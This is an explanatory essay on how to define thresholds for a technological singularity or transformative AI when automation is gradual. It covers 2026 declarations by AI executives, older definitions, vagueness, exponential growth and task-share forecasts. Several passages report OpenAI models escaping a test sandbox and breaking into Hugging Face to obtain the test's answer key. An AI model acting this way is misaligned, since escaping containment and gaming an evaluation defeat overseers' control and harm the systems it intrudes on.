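# Defining thresholds for transformative change under gradual automation

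## What "singularity" means and what a threshold must specify

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which earlier patterns no longer hold, because technological change is too fast or humans drive too little of it. Most people who use the term today are thinking of artificial intelligence (AI) that overtakes human intelligence and then improves itself far beyond it. Forecasters often prefer the term transformative AI, for AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Either term needs a threshold, a stated condition that separates the time before a transformation from the time after it. This condition is hard to state when machines take over human work gradually, one task or job at a time. By 2026 people already disagreed about whether they had crossed the threshold.

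### The declarations of 2026

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it, posted in January that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, was more careful, closing Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In a podcast released on 25 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

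The July remarks came just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their sandbox (a sealed-off testing environment) during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to get the test's answer key. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent AI advances, including this break-in.

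These men probably did not mean the same thing. Hassabis told Semafor, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". That is hard to reconcile with "foothills", which come before the mountain. In Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", the change arrives gradually and each new capability soon becomes routine. The essay mentions a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. But Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained* that Altman explicitly distinguished this from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, avoids the word and talks about "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history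 is here* (2026).

Someone can believe that AI has reached one milestone and still dismiss another. In March, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking, had effectively arrived. But The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

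Most of the researchers whom journalists asked said no, but they were applying different tests. Shivam collects several of the replies:

- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that not even Altman believed the claim, because Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Here the test is how much AI research AI does.
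- Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". This rules out one test without supplying another.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems fall short because they cannot keep learning after training.
- Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto looked for purposes. AI systems "do not want anything", he said, and whatever aims they seem to have come from people.
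- James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. For him the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already slipped out of human control.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, drew the opposite conclusion from Barrat about the same break-in. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping a sandbox would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that humans had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. More facts about the incident would probably not settle the disagreement, because Barrat and Jackson have different criteria for a singularity.

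In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of the executives had defined the term. He then tries several definitions himself. Technology has not escaped human control, since people can still switch it off, and humans have not merged with machines through brain implants. To test whether AI can do anything the best human expert can do, Marcus used a list of ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counted no more than two that AI could manage. That count dates from the summer. *Is This the Singularity?* recounts that OpenAI has since announced that an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This may bear on one of the ten tasks, making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, but the list covers much more than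 mathematics, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus's complaint about definitions doesn't depend on the count.

The word "singularity" was still used just as loosely in November. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), part of a magazine package titled "Welcome to the Singularity", gathered views on whether AI can share human values, whether people should merge their brains with it, and whether it will ever be conscious. Answers to these questions need not tell us how fast technology is changing.

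### Three older meanings

The earliest well-known use of "singularity" concerned the pace of change in human life, whatever its cause, rather than intelligent machines specifically. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about how quickly technology was changing the way people live. Von Neumann thought this acceleration gave the impression of an approaching "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

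In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism, in a passage that Marcus reproduces. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can. That machine could presumably design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

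Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. To start the loop, a machine only has to surpass people at designing machines, even if it is bad at other tasks such as screenwriting. Someone following Good could therefore set the threshold at superiority in everything, as Marcus does, or at superiority in AI research, which might come much sooner.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author, made unpredictability central to the singularity in 1993. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world because new rules would apply. The name suggests black holes, where the equations of relativity stop making sense. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quotes Vinge as saying that the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved.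 His version is difficult to use as a threshold, because nobody in 1960 could forecast the world of 2060 either, and unpredictability depends on who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead.

These ideas describe changes that could happen separately. Technology could rapidly remake daily life without any machine ever designing its successor, and an intelligence explosion could start in a few laboratories while most people's lives went on as before. But some writers treat the meaning of "singularity" as settled. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, say that it has a precise meaning, taken from Vinge, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and the system repeatedly improves itself. They argue that today's AI does neither.

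Their case against self-improvement is that a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine its behavior, stay the same while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from it. This seems right about single models, but Good's loop runs from one machine to the next, and a model with unchanging weights could still help design its successor. Their other argument seems stronger to the extent that it applies to any definition that uses the word "surpass". Machines already far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that a child can do, so there is no single scale on which to mark when machines surpass people.

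Writers also disagree about whether the singularity would be a sudden break. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the supposed singularity as a "fundamental discontinuity in human history", after which humanity's fate depends largely on how it interacts with artificial agents. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book made the word popular, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. Quiroz-Gutierrez reads him as predicting an unmistakable break. Altman's gentle version has no such break, and if he is right, "singularity" may no longer be a good name for what happens.

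### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition avoids the argument over how to rank AI capabilities, because a collection of narrow systems, none much like a human mind, would qualify if the effects were large enough.

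Karnofsky's definition is still vague, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) try to sharpen it in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. They compare it with three others and find all four somewhat ambiguous. For example, it is unclear how large a "radical" change in wealth or power must be, or in what respect a change must be comparable to the industrial revolution. They also point out that consultants and governments were already describing AI as transforming business, but meant a far smaller change.

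Their proposal starts from what they call practically irreversible change, which is change that no group could undo once it has happened, even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity is one of their examples, since removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade so badly that a great many people would probably die. Nuclear weapons are another, because their invention permanently changed how great powers reason about war.

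Irreversibility alone can't make a change transformative. The QWERTY keyboard is very hard to get rid of, but nobody thinks it remade civilisation. So Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add breadth, which is how many parts of life the change reaches, and extremity, which is how large the change is. Together these give three levels.

| Level | What changes, practically irreversibly | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
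|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models as a general way of working with machines |
| Radically transformative | As above, and far enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that can do most economically relevant tasks |

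Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for the bottom row, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative. They use plain "transformative AI" for the middle row, a change about as big as electricity. Forecasters who give dates for transformative AI generally use the term in Karnofsky's sense, so a reader who takes them to mean the middle row will think they are predicting something much more modest.

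Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone show what separates the bottom two rows by plotting average world output and war-making capacity over roughly four thousand years. Both curves bend sharply upwards around the industrial revolution, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that no single technology has had as large an effect on its own. Change need not move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed one domain without directly leading to broader change, and a radical transformation might come without a smaller one first to serve as a warning.

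The scheme is useful for sorting claims by size, but less useful for dating a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify a technology by its *potential* to cause irreversible change, so an AI system could belong in the bottom row before it had any effect outside the laboratory. Waiting for the change itself would require someone to judge that no motivated group could reverse it, which can be tested directly only if such a group tries.

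### What a usable threshold has to state

For two people to look at the same world and agree on whether it has crossed a threshold, the threshold has to state at least four things:

- The variable, which is the quantity that it is about, such as the share of tasks that machines do or the yearly growth rate of the economy.
- The cutoff, which is the value of that variable at which the crossing happens.
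- The domain, meaning where one measures: a company, an industry, a country or the whole world.
- The evidence that would show the crossing, including who collects it and whether outsiders can see it.

A familiar example is the rule of thumb that a country is in recession after two consecutive quarters of falling output. The variable is the quarterly change in real gross domestic product, the cutoff is below zero twice in a row, the domain is one national economy, and the evidence is the national accounts. Economists disagree about whether this is a good rule, and some would also consider employment, but they rarely disagree about whether a country has met it.

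Altman's "we are now, like, in the singularity" does badly by this standard. In the podcast he compares the present with a decade ago, when he and his colleagues discussed superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it, but he doesn't specify a variable. One candidate is scientists' productivity. In his 2025 essay, as quoted by Fortune (2025), he said he had heard from scientists that AI made them two or three times more productive. Even if that is the variable, he gives no cutoff, and one is needed because better tools have been raising the productivity of toolmakers for a very long time. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that using tools to make better tools is as old as flint, and in computing as old as compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a machine can run.

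The domain is also unclear, because "we" could mean OpenAI, the AI industry or everyone alive. Many people connected the remark with the Hugging Face break-in, but a security failure is weak evidence of how productive scientists are. Altman's other statement, the one Russell held against him, is much closer to a threshold. It has a variable (the share of research that AI does), a domain (OpenAI) and a date (March 2028). It lacks a cutoff, since "significant fraction" could mean a tenth or nine tenths, and it gives outsiders no way to check it.

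A threshold must specify a cutoff as well as a variable. TechCentral, a South African technology site, asked two local experts whether the singularity had begun, and both judged it by recursive self-improvement. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at the firm Bridge Capital, said it had, because Claude would design and write its own next version, with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, would not say so with confidence. He thought it would be an important step if AI began *materially* accelerating the creation of better AI. Their disagreement seems to come from the lack of a cutoff, although the site presents it as agreement about the test and disagreement about the result. Sidley counts the beginning of the process, while Rosman is waiting for a certain amount of it. Rosman also said that much of the evidence will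 at first be held inside the companies, so everyone else will partly depend on what they choose to disclose.

Human direction of AI research comes in degrees, so a threshold based on it needs a chosen cutoff. People can set the research goal and leave the rest to machines, or check every result, or check one in a hundred. Shivam is more hopeful about this variable, and writes that a machine is either improving its own successor without human direction or it isn't, which would give the threshold a built-in cutoff. How far AI has sped up AI research also has to be measured, and that measure needs a cutoff too.

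A threshold that states all four parts is usable but not necessarily good. "Machines write 50% of the world's limericks" could meet all four requirements, yet crossing it would not indicate a transformation. A good threshold also needs a reason to expect life to be different after it is crossed. If the variable rises smoothly, it may be hard to give such a reason for choosing one cutoff over nearby values.

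### Tasks, uses and bottlenecks

Three distinctions affect nearly every candidate threshold. The first is between a task, which is one piece of work, and a role, which is the bundle of tasks and responsibilities that one person or office holds. Altman has estimated that AI could come to do 30 to 40% of the tasks that people do now, according to Vesti.bg's *„Чаках това през целия си живот“*, a Bulgarian news report. The share of roles eliminated could be different, because it depends on how the automated tasks are distributed. Suppose ten people in an office each do ten tasks, and machines take over 40 of the 100. The machines could take four tasks from each person, changing all ten roles but eliminating none, or they could take all the tasks of four people, eliminating four roles.

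Responsibilities complicate this further, because somebody may hold a role mainly to answer for the result. Counting tasks can also overstate how much of a role has been automated. Anthropic disclosed that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. TechCentral points out that building a successor model also involves decisions about its architecture, training data, evaluation and alignment (getting it to do what people intend). The 80% figure covers only writing code, which is a large task within that role.

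A second gap lies between what AI can do and what people use it for. Axios argues that even a rapid intelligence explosion in the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work and employees have to decide when to trust the systems. Adoption can also reverse. Marcus describes employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and later quietly rehired people. A threshold for capability and a threshold for use could therefore be years apart, and a forecaster who doesn't say which one they mean can claim to be right throughout that period. Wider use can also be transformative without any new capability. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the surveillance technology of the time could irreversibly change the power of states if governments deployed it widely enough.

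The last distinction comes from economics. Two inputs are complements if each is worth more when the other is plentiful, and substitutes if one can replace the other. Suppose a clerk in a law office drafts ten contracts a day, and a lawyer checks all ten before they go out. A machine that drafts a hundred a day is a substitute for the clerk, but the office still sends out only ten, because the lawyer can't check any more than before. Drafting and checking are complements, so an extra hour of the lawyer's time is now worth more, because it lets the office send out more contracts.

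The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input or task can stand in for another. In the law office it is zero, because output is the smaller of two numbers, drafts and checks. It would be infinite if extra drafts could fully make up for missing checks. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however abundant the other becomes. The office has fully automated one of its two tasks, which saves the clerk's wages but doesn't raise output. If the machine then learns to check contracts as reliably as the lawyer does, output could jump from ten contracts a day to as many as the machine can both draft and check, even though this step, like the first, automates only one task.

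## Why gradual automation has no obvious dividing line

An economy has many thousands of tasks. Unlike the task of checking in the law office, most are so small that automating one more would hardly look like the start of a new era. This makes it hard to say where a new era would begin, especially when growth is exponential, memories are short and evidence arrives slowly.

### One more task

The difficulty is a version of the sorites paradox, a puzzle usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides and named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, so it seems to follow that a million grains are not a heap. The same argument works for automation:

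1. An economy in which machines do none of the tasks is not transformed.
2. If an economy with *n* automated tasks is not transformed, then an economy with *n* + 1 automated tasks isn't either.
3. So an economy in which machines do every task is not transformed.

The conclusion is hard to believe and the first step is hard to deny, so the second step, that automating one more task never makes the difference, must be wrong. But rejecting it means accepting that for some *n* a single task does make the difference, and nobody can say what *n* is. The argument also works in reverse. If we start with a fully automated economy and hand tasks back to people one at a time, it seems that even a wholly manual economy is transformed. People who say that nothing fundamental has changed because each AI model is only slightly better than the last are using the forward version. The reverse version would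 date the start of the singularity to the first stone tool.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a sorites argument. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that determines whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must apply at one end and not at the other. Automation may not meet the second condition. If one task is a bottleneck, as checking was in the law office, automating it can make a large difference, and then step 2 is false for an ordinary economic reason. The paradox applies fully only where the effects of automation build up smoothly.

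Philosophers have several theories about those cases, with different consequences for a cutoff. Defenders of the epistemic theory, such as Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, the way people use "transformed" fixes an exact number, say 6,412 tasks out of 10,000, but nobody knows enough about usage, or about how it fixes boundaries, to work out the number. Someone who announced the transformation at task 6,412 would be right by luck. Even supporters grant that the theory is counterintuitive, and it wouldn't help two forecasters settle a bet.

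Supervaluationists think that the way we use the word "transformed" leaves several cutoffs equally acceptable. Suppose these are 50%, 70% and 90% of tasks automated. It is true that an economy at 30% is untransformed, because it falls below all three, and true that an economy at 95% is transformed, because it exceeds all three. At 60%, neither description is true, because the economy is above one cutoff and below the other two. On this view, it is still true that a cutoff exists, since every acceptable way of drawing the line includes one, but no particular number can truly be called the cutoff. Critics find that hard to accept. Still, it seems sensible in practice for forecasters to report a date for each reasonable cutoff and treat as settled only what holds for all of them.

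A third group of theories treats truth as a matter of degree. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, and "this economy is transformed" becomes 0.01 truer with each task that machines take over. In one standard logic, due to Jan Łukasiewicz, an if-then statement whose second half is less true than its first falls short of full truth by the difference. Every instance of step 2 is then 0.99 true. Each instance seems true because it nearly is, but a hundred small losses of truth take the argument from a true premise to a false conclusion. This resolves the paradox, but someone now has to justify saying 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a law that takes effect when the economy is transformed still needs a yes-or-no answer.

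The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* shows another way to get a smooth curve, using the word "tall". If the cutoff varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, instead of staying fixed, the probability that a man's height exceeds it rises from about 16% at 175 cm to 50% at 180 cm and 84% at 185 cm. A survey asking many people where they would draw the line for "transformed" could produce a similar curve.

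Adding a transition period between the old world and the new one doesn't help much, because it replaces one unclear boundary with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that twilight lies between day and night, but that it is just as unclear when twilight begins. Similarly, if someone says that the world is "entering" the singularity, it is hard to place both the start and the end of that transition.

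### Exponential growth has no special point

Many people look for the threshold in the shape of a graph, at the place where progress seems to turn sharply upwards. If progress is exponential, there is no such place. Let some measure of technology be

x(t) = e^(gt),

where *t* is time in years and *g* is the growth rate. Its rate of change is g·e^(gt), which is *g* times its current level, so the proportional rate of change is *g* at every moment. Over any full year the measure is multiplied by e^g, whichever year that is. Over *t* years starting from any date *s*, it grows by the factor

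x(s + t) / x(s) = e^(gt),

and *s* has dropped out. People who take their own day as the unit of measurement will therefore see the same curve whenever they live.

Suppose the measure doubles every ten years, so that *g* is about 0.069. In fifty years it will be 32 times today's level, and fifty years ago it was 1/32 of today's level. People a century ago would have found the same ratios. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science in 2026 that from anywhere on an exponential curve, things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". He concluded that feeling that we are at a critical point is poor evidence that we are at one.

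The visible bend in a graph of exponential growth comes from the choice of axes. Stretching the vertical axis moves the bend to an earlier date, and plotting the logarithm removes it, because ln x(t) = gt is a straight line. The curve reaches any given level X at a definite time, t = (ln X)/g, but the reason for caring about that level has to come from outside the curve. For example, machines at that level might cost less than people.

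Seth also thinks that we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. The formula doesn't quite support this, since a pure exponential has no special point in hindsight either. Some other growth models do have a special date, when output becomes infinite. Hindsight also helps if the growth rate itself changed, though we should expect to date the change only years after it happened. If an economy's growth rises from 2% to 4% a year, output after one year is only about 2% higher than it would have been, which a good harvest or a later revision of the statistics might also explain. After ten years it is 21% higher.

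### What people stop counting

Conservationists use the term "shifting baselines" to describe how each generation takes the world it grew up in as normal. A young fisher, for example, doesn't know how small her catch is compared with those of the past. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, applies the idea to automation. Few people now notice that laundresses, telephone operators, bus conductors and the secretarial pool are gone. Bell ringers may have been the first to lose work to automation, when clockwork began to play melodies on church bells in the 11th century. Farming occupied about 60% of the population in parts of Europe by the 1500s, compared with under 10% of workers in industrialised countries today. Weber suggests that more than nine tenths of today's jobs would look made up to a 10th-century farmer.

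The list of work keeps changing, which is a problem for any threshold based on how much work machines do. Suppose people do 100 tasks, and in each decade machines take over the 30 oldest while people invent 30 new ones. After four decades, machines do 120 tasks and people still do 100. The share of work that machines have taken over is then 100% if we count only the original tasks, about 55% if we count every task now done, and 0% if we count only what people do now, as someone who had forgotten the old tasks might.

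People also revise what counts as intelligence. Weber discusses the "AI effect", in which people stop calling something AI once it works reliably. Reading printed text by machine was a classic AI problem until researchers solved it, and then people saw it as a mere utility. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people say it is just a computation.

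Some of this revision is reasonable. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and chess programs showed that it didn't. Seth makes a similar point about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He says that what it takes to convince people changes, and he thinks the test measures human gullibility more than machine intelligence. But if people redefine a threshold whenever a machine reaches it, no machine will ever cross it.

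Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes a related problem with the term "AGI", which she compares to a fuzzy cloud. When AI was still far from the cloud, the differences between definitions hardly mattered, and if AI had improved evenly, it might have met every definition at about the same time. But AI's abilities are very uneven, and by 2026 the best systems were inside the cloud, meeting some definitions but falling well short of others. So serious people could say that AGI had arrived while others put it a decade or more away.

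Shifting baselines may matter less if change is fast. Weber notes that they depend on change happening over generations, so that children see as normal what their parents still find odd. People whose occupation disappears mid-career notice the change, as the Luddites did when machines threatened their trades in early 19th-century England. But people might notice a large change without being able to say when it became a transformation.

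### Dating the industrial revolution

Even with hindsight, historians disagree about the dates of the British industrial revolution, one of the two standard comparisons for transformative AI. Arnold Toynbee, whose lectures popularised the term in the 1880s, dated its start to around 1760. Walt Rostow argued in 1960 that growth became self-sustaining during a "take-off" between 1783 and 1802. Before Rostow, John Nef had identified an earlier industrial revolution, based on coal, between 1540 and 1640.

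Historians disagree about how abrupt the Industrial Revolution was, in part because their estimates of growth differ. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British growth accelerated strongly after 1780. Nicholas Crafts revised their estimates downwards in 1985, partly because the older figures gave too much weight to a few fast-growing industries such as cotton.

| Period | Deane and Cole: total output, per year | Deane and Cole: output per head, per year | Crafts: total output, per year | Crafts: output per head, per year |
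|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1801 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

On Deane and Cole's older estimates, Britain's output per head roughly doubled between 1780 and 1831. On Crafts's revised estimates, it rose by about a quarter. Suppose a statistician in 1780 had set the threshold for a transformed economy at growth in output per head of 1% a year, averaged over a couple of decades. On Deane and Cole's figures Britain crossed it before 1801, but on Crafts's it still had not done so by 1831. Although the threshold was precise, two centuries later the date Britain crossed it still depended on how much weight historians gave cotton in their estimates.

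Other historians object to measuring the change with national averages. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that these averages hide radical change in particular regions and industries, and in the work of women and children. Crafts himself thought the structure of the economy had changed a great deal, with workers leaving farming unusually early. So historians can accept the lower growth figures and still think there was a revolution.

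Looking back may also introduce an error. The philosopher Diana Raffman studied how speakers classify the cases in a sorites series, which moves in small steps from one category to another, for instance from blue to green. On her account, when a speaker switches to a new word, she also becomes disposed to apply it to some of the preceding cases, which she had just classified the other way. If people treat historical periods similarly, those who decide that a new era has begun will tend to date its start earlier than they would have accepted at the time.

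### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a stronger conclusion in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, 2025). They argue that no level of AI capability will bring sudden effects, so nobody would have reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

In "AGI is not a milestone", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the nuclear bomb built by the Manhattan Project. The bomb was a good milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded, and because it immediately changed the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither feature. Its economic effects will depend on useful products, trained workers, reorganised companies and new laws, which took decades to develop for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the industrial revolution, growth averaged below 3% a year,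 and was remarkable because it lasted.

Their other main argument is that people care about AGI because of its effects but want to define it as a property of an AI system, and the two are only loosely connected. OpenAI's 2018 definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is about effects, so whether a system meets it depends partly on what society lets the system do. However capable an AI is, it cannot take over a medical researcher's job if nobody allows it to run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands causes, are hard to check. Benchmark scores are easy to check, but defining AGI by them encourages developers to build systems that do well on the benchmark and may not be useful elsewhere.

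The choice of threshold seems to involve a trade-off. Capability thresholds can give early warning, but the effects of those capabilities are uncertain, whereas thresholds based on effects measure what people care about but detect changes late.

The claim that diffusion will take decades is less secure, because it relies on evidence from earlier technologies, which could not help with their own adoption. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to learn this by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits the speed. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asks whether systems might get better at transferring what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect. If they did, each new use would need less learning on the job, and past diffusion times would be a poor guide.

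Narayanan and Kapoor also make an exception for recursive self-improvement, which they allow could be possible and might bring some discontinuities. They consider early warning systems for it important, but argue that definitions of AGI don't capture it, since AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. That leaves room for other milestones, and Toner recommends naming the specific development that one expects to change everything, such as fully automated AI research, and explaining why it would.

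### Arbitrary cutoffs that work

Someone who accepts that gradual change has no obvious dividing line can still want a cutoff. The law in most countries treats people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although nobody thinks that a person matures overnight. "Child" is vague enough for a sorites argument, which adds one day at a time until a 100-year-old counts as a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. But a speaker who openly adopts that definition for a special purpose no longer has to defend the exact line as true. We can judge the definition by whether it is simple, close to ordinary usage and fruitful.

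A cutoff for AI could be useful in the same way. Two forecasters who name different years for "transformative AI" may disagree about the future or may only have different cutoffs in mind. With a shared cutoff, they can find out which. Even the wording of a survey question can move experts' answers by decades. A government could also announce that it will extend unemployment insurance if the share of adults in work falls below a stated level. That threshold would be actionable because of the government's commitment, whether or not anything else changed on the day it was crossed.

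The age of majority has advantages that AI thresholds lack, however. Everyone ages at the same rate, birth certificates are hard to dispute, and people can't change how soon they turn eighteen. AI companies can train for a benchmark, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these companies have strong financial incentives to declare that they have reached AGI. Many countries also set different ages for driving, voting and buying alcohol. Similarly, a cutoff that suits unemployment insurance may be far too late for laboratory security.

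### Smooth costs and sudden adoption

The argument so far rests on the assumption that small changes in technology have small effects. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) model a company that chooses between people and AI, and conclude that small changes can have large effects. If they are right, gradual progress could produce an obvious dividing line.

In their model each worker, human or AI, has a cost that includes risk. For a person it is H = C + λR, where *C* is pay and related costs, *R* is the risk of errors, absence and turnover, and λ is how much the company minds risk. For an AI system it is A = C′ + λR′, where R′ combines unreliability, legal exposure and damage to the company's reputation. If a person does a share *q* of a task and AI does the rest, the total cost is

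K = qH + (1 − q)A.

Moving a small share *δ* of the work from the person to the AI changes the cost by *δ*(*A* − *H*). If *A* is below *H*, every such move saves money, so the company should give the AI all the work. If *A* is above *H*, it should give the AI none. The best share for the AI therefore jumps from zero to one when *A* falls below *H*, even if *A* falls slowly.

Banerjee and Singh illustrate the model with a professional-services firm that employs 256 analysts. An analyst costs $94,000 a year plus $7,500 for risk, or $101,500. The AI costs about $11,000 plus $30,000 for risk, or about $41,000, so it is already cheaper in this example. If the AI's risk were higher and their other numbers stayed the same, the switch would be abrupt. With λ at 1.5, the AI costs slightly more than an analyst when its risk estimate, R′, is $61,000 and slightly less when R′ is $60,000. A fall of less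 than 2% in that estimate would then move the work of all 256 analysts to the AI.

The paper contains mathematical results and forecasts about real companies, and they need different kinds of support.

| Result | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting work to AI saves money exactly when AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower | Theorem | Costs proportional to the share of work |
| The cheapest worker should get the whole task, unless there is a tie | Theorem | The same, and no limits on who does what |
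| Small cost changes alter nothing until two costs cross | Theorem | The same |
| As AI gets cheaper, the best allocation moves only towards AI | Theorem | Fixed human costs and rules, no cost of switching |
| Real adoption stays near zero and then spreads rapidly, without a smooth S-curve | Untested prediction | Companies behaving much as the model recommends |
| Regulatory approval sets off bursts of adoption | Untested prediction | Approval sharply reducing legal risk |

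The theorems concern what a cost-minimising company should do. Banerjee and Singh say that the model doesn't forecast labour markets, and they propose tests of its predictions but don't carry them out. The model can't show that AI replacement is sudden, so they go too far when they write that the threshold rule explains why it appears sudden.

The jump also depends heavily on the straight-line cost formula. Banerjee and Singh note that with curved costs, interactions between workers or limits on allocation, the best choice may be a mixture that changes gradually. For example, if AI handled routine cases cheaply but each harder case cost more, the company would give it the routine cases first and extend its share as it improved. The model also leaves out complementary tasks, such as drafting and checking.

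Even if each task switched to AI overnight, the economy as a whole might automate gradually. Its automated share at any date is the share of tasks for which AI has already become cheaper than human labor. If 1,000 equally large tasks switch at evenly spaced dates over twenty years, 50 switch each year and the automated share rises by five percentage points a year. The share jumps visibly only if many tasks switch together, for instance because one new model makes AI more reliable at all of them.

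Shared development costs could also lead many firms to automate at about the same time. In the example, training the AI costs $500,000, which is about $2,000 per position for 256 positions but $100,000 per position for a firm with only five analysts. That firm should keep its analysts if it pays for the training alone. If fifty such firms share the cost, all should switch, and each firm that joins makes switching cheaper for the next. Banerjee and Singh treat the number of deployments as fixed and leave this feedback for future work, but it may be a better reason to expect sudden adoption across an industry than the jump within a single firm.

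## Thresholds based on the share of work machines do

If machines take over tasks one after another, an obvious threshold is a cutoff for the share of work automated. That share can be measured across all paid work or within one field, such as AI research, and it can count either the work machines already do or the work they could do. Forecasters have made these choices differently, and the choices can shift the crossing date by decades.

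### The main definitions

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) define transformative AI as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans for at least 50% of economically useful work. They chose 50% while acknowledging that researchers had not agreed on how much change should count. As with Karnofsky's definition, a collection of narrow systems could qualify.

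To make the definition concrete enough for a survey, they asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI could feasibly do a given percentage of "human tasks" at least as well as a typical person. Human tasks were all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay. This changed the definition in two ways. The question was about when AI could replace people, not when it would. Read literally, it also counts each unique task once, however many people do it, so driving a lorry has the same weight as tuning a harpsichord.

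Among the 164 people who completed the survey, the median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of tasks in 2018 and would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. When asked when AI would have even odds of reaching a given share, the median respondent said 10 years for 50% of tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%. AI would therefore cross the threshold in 2028, 2043 or 2068, depending on the share chosen. Going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years, as long as going from the 2018 level to 90%, and those last tasks may matter most for output if they are bottlenecks. Fifteen respondents thought AI would never reach 99%, and five of them thought it would never reach even 50%.

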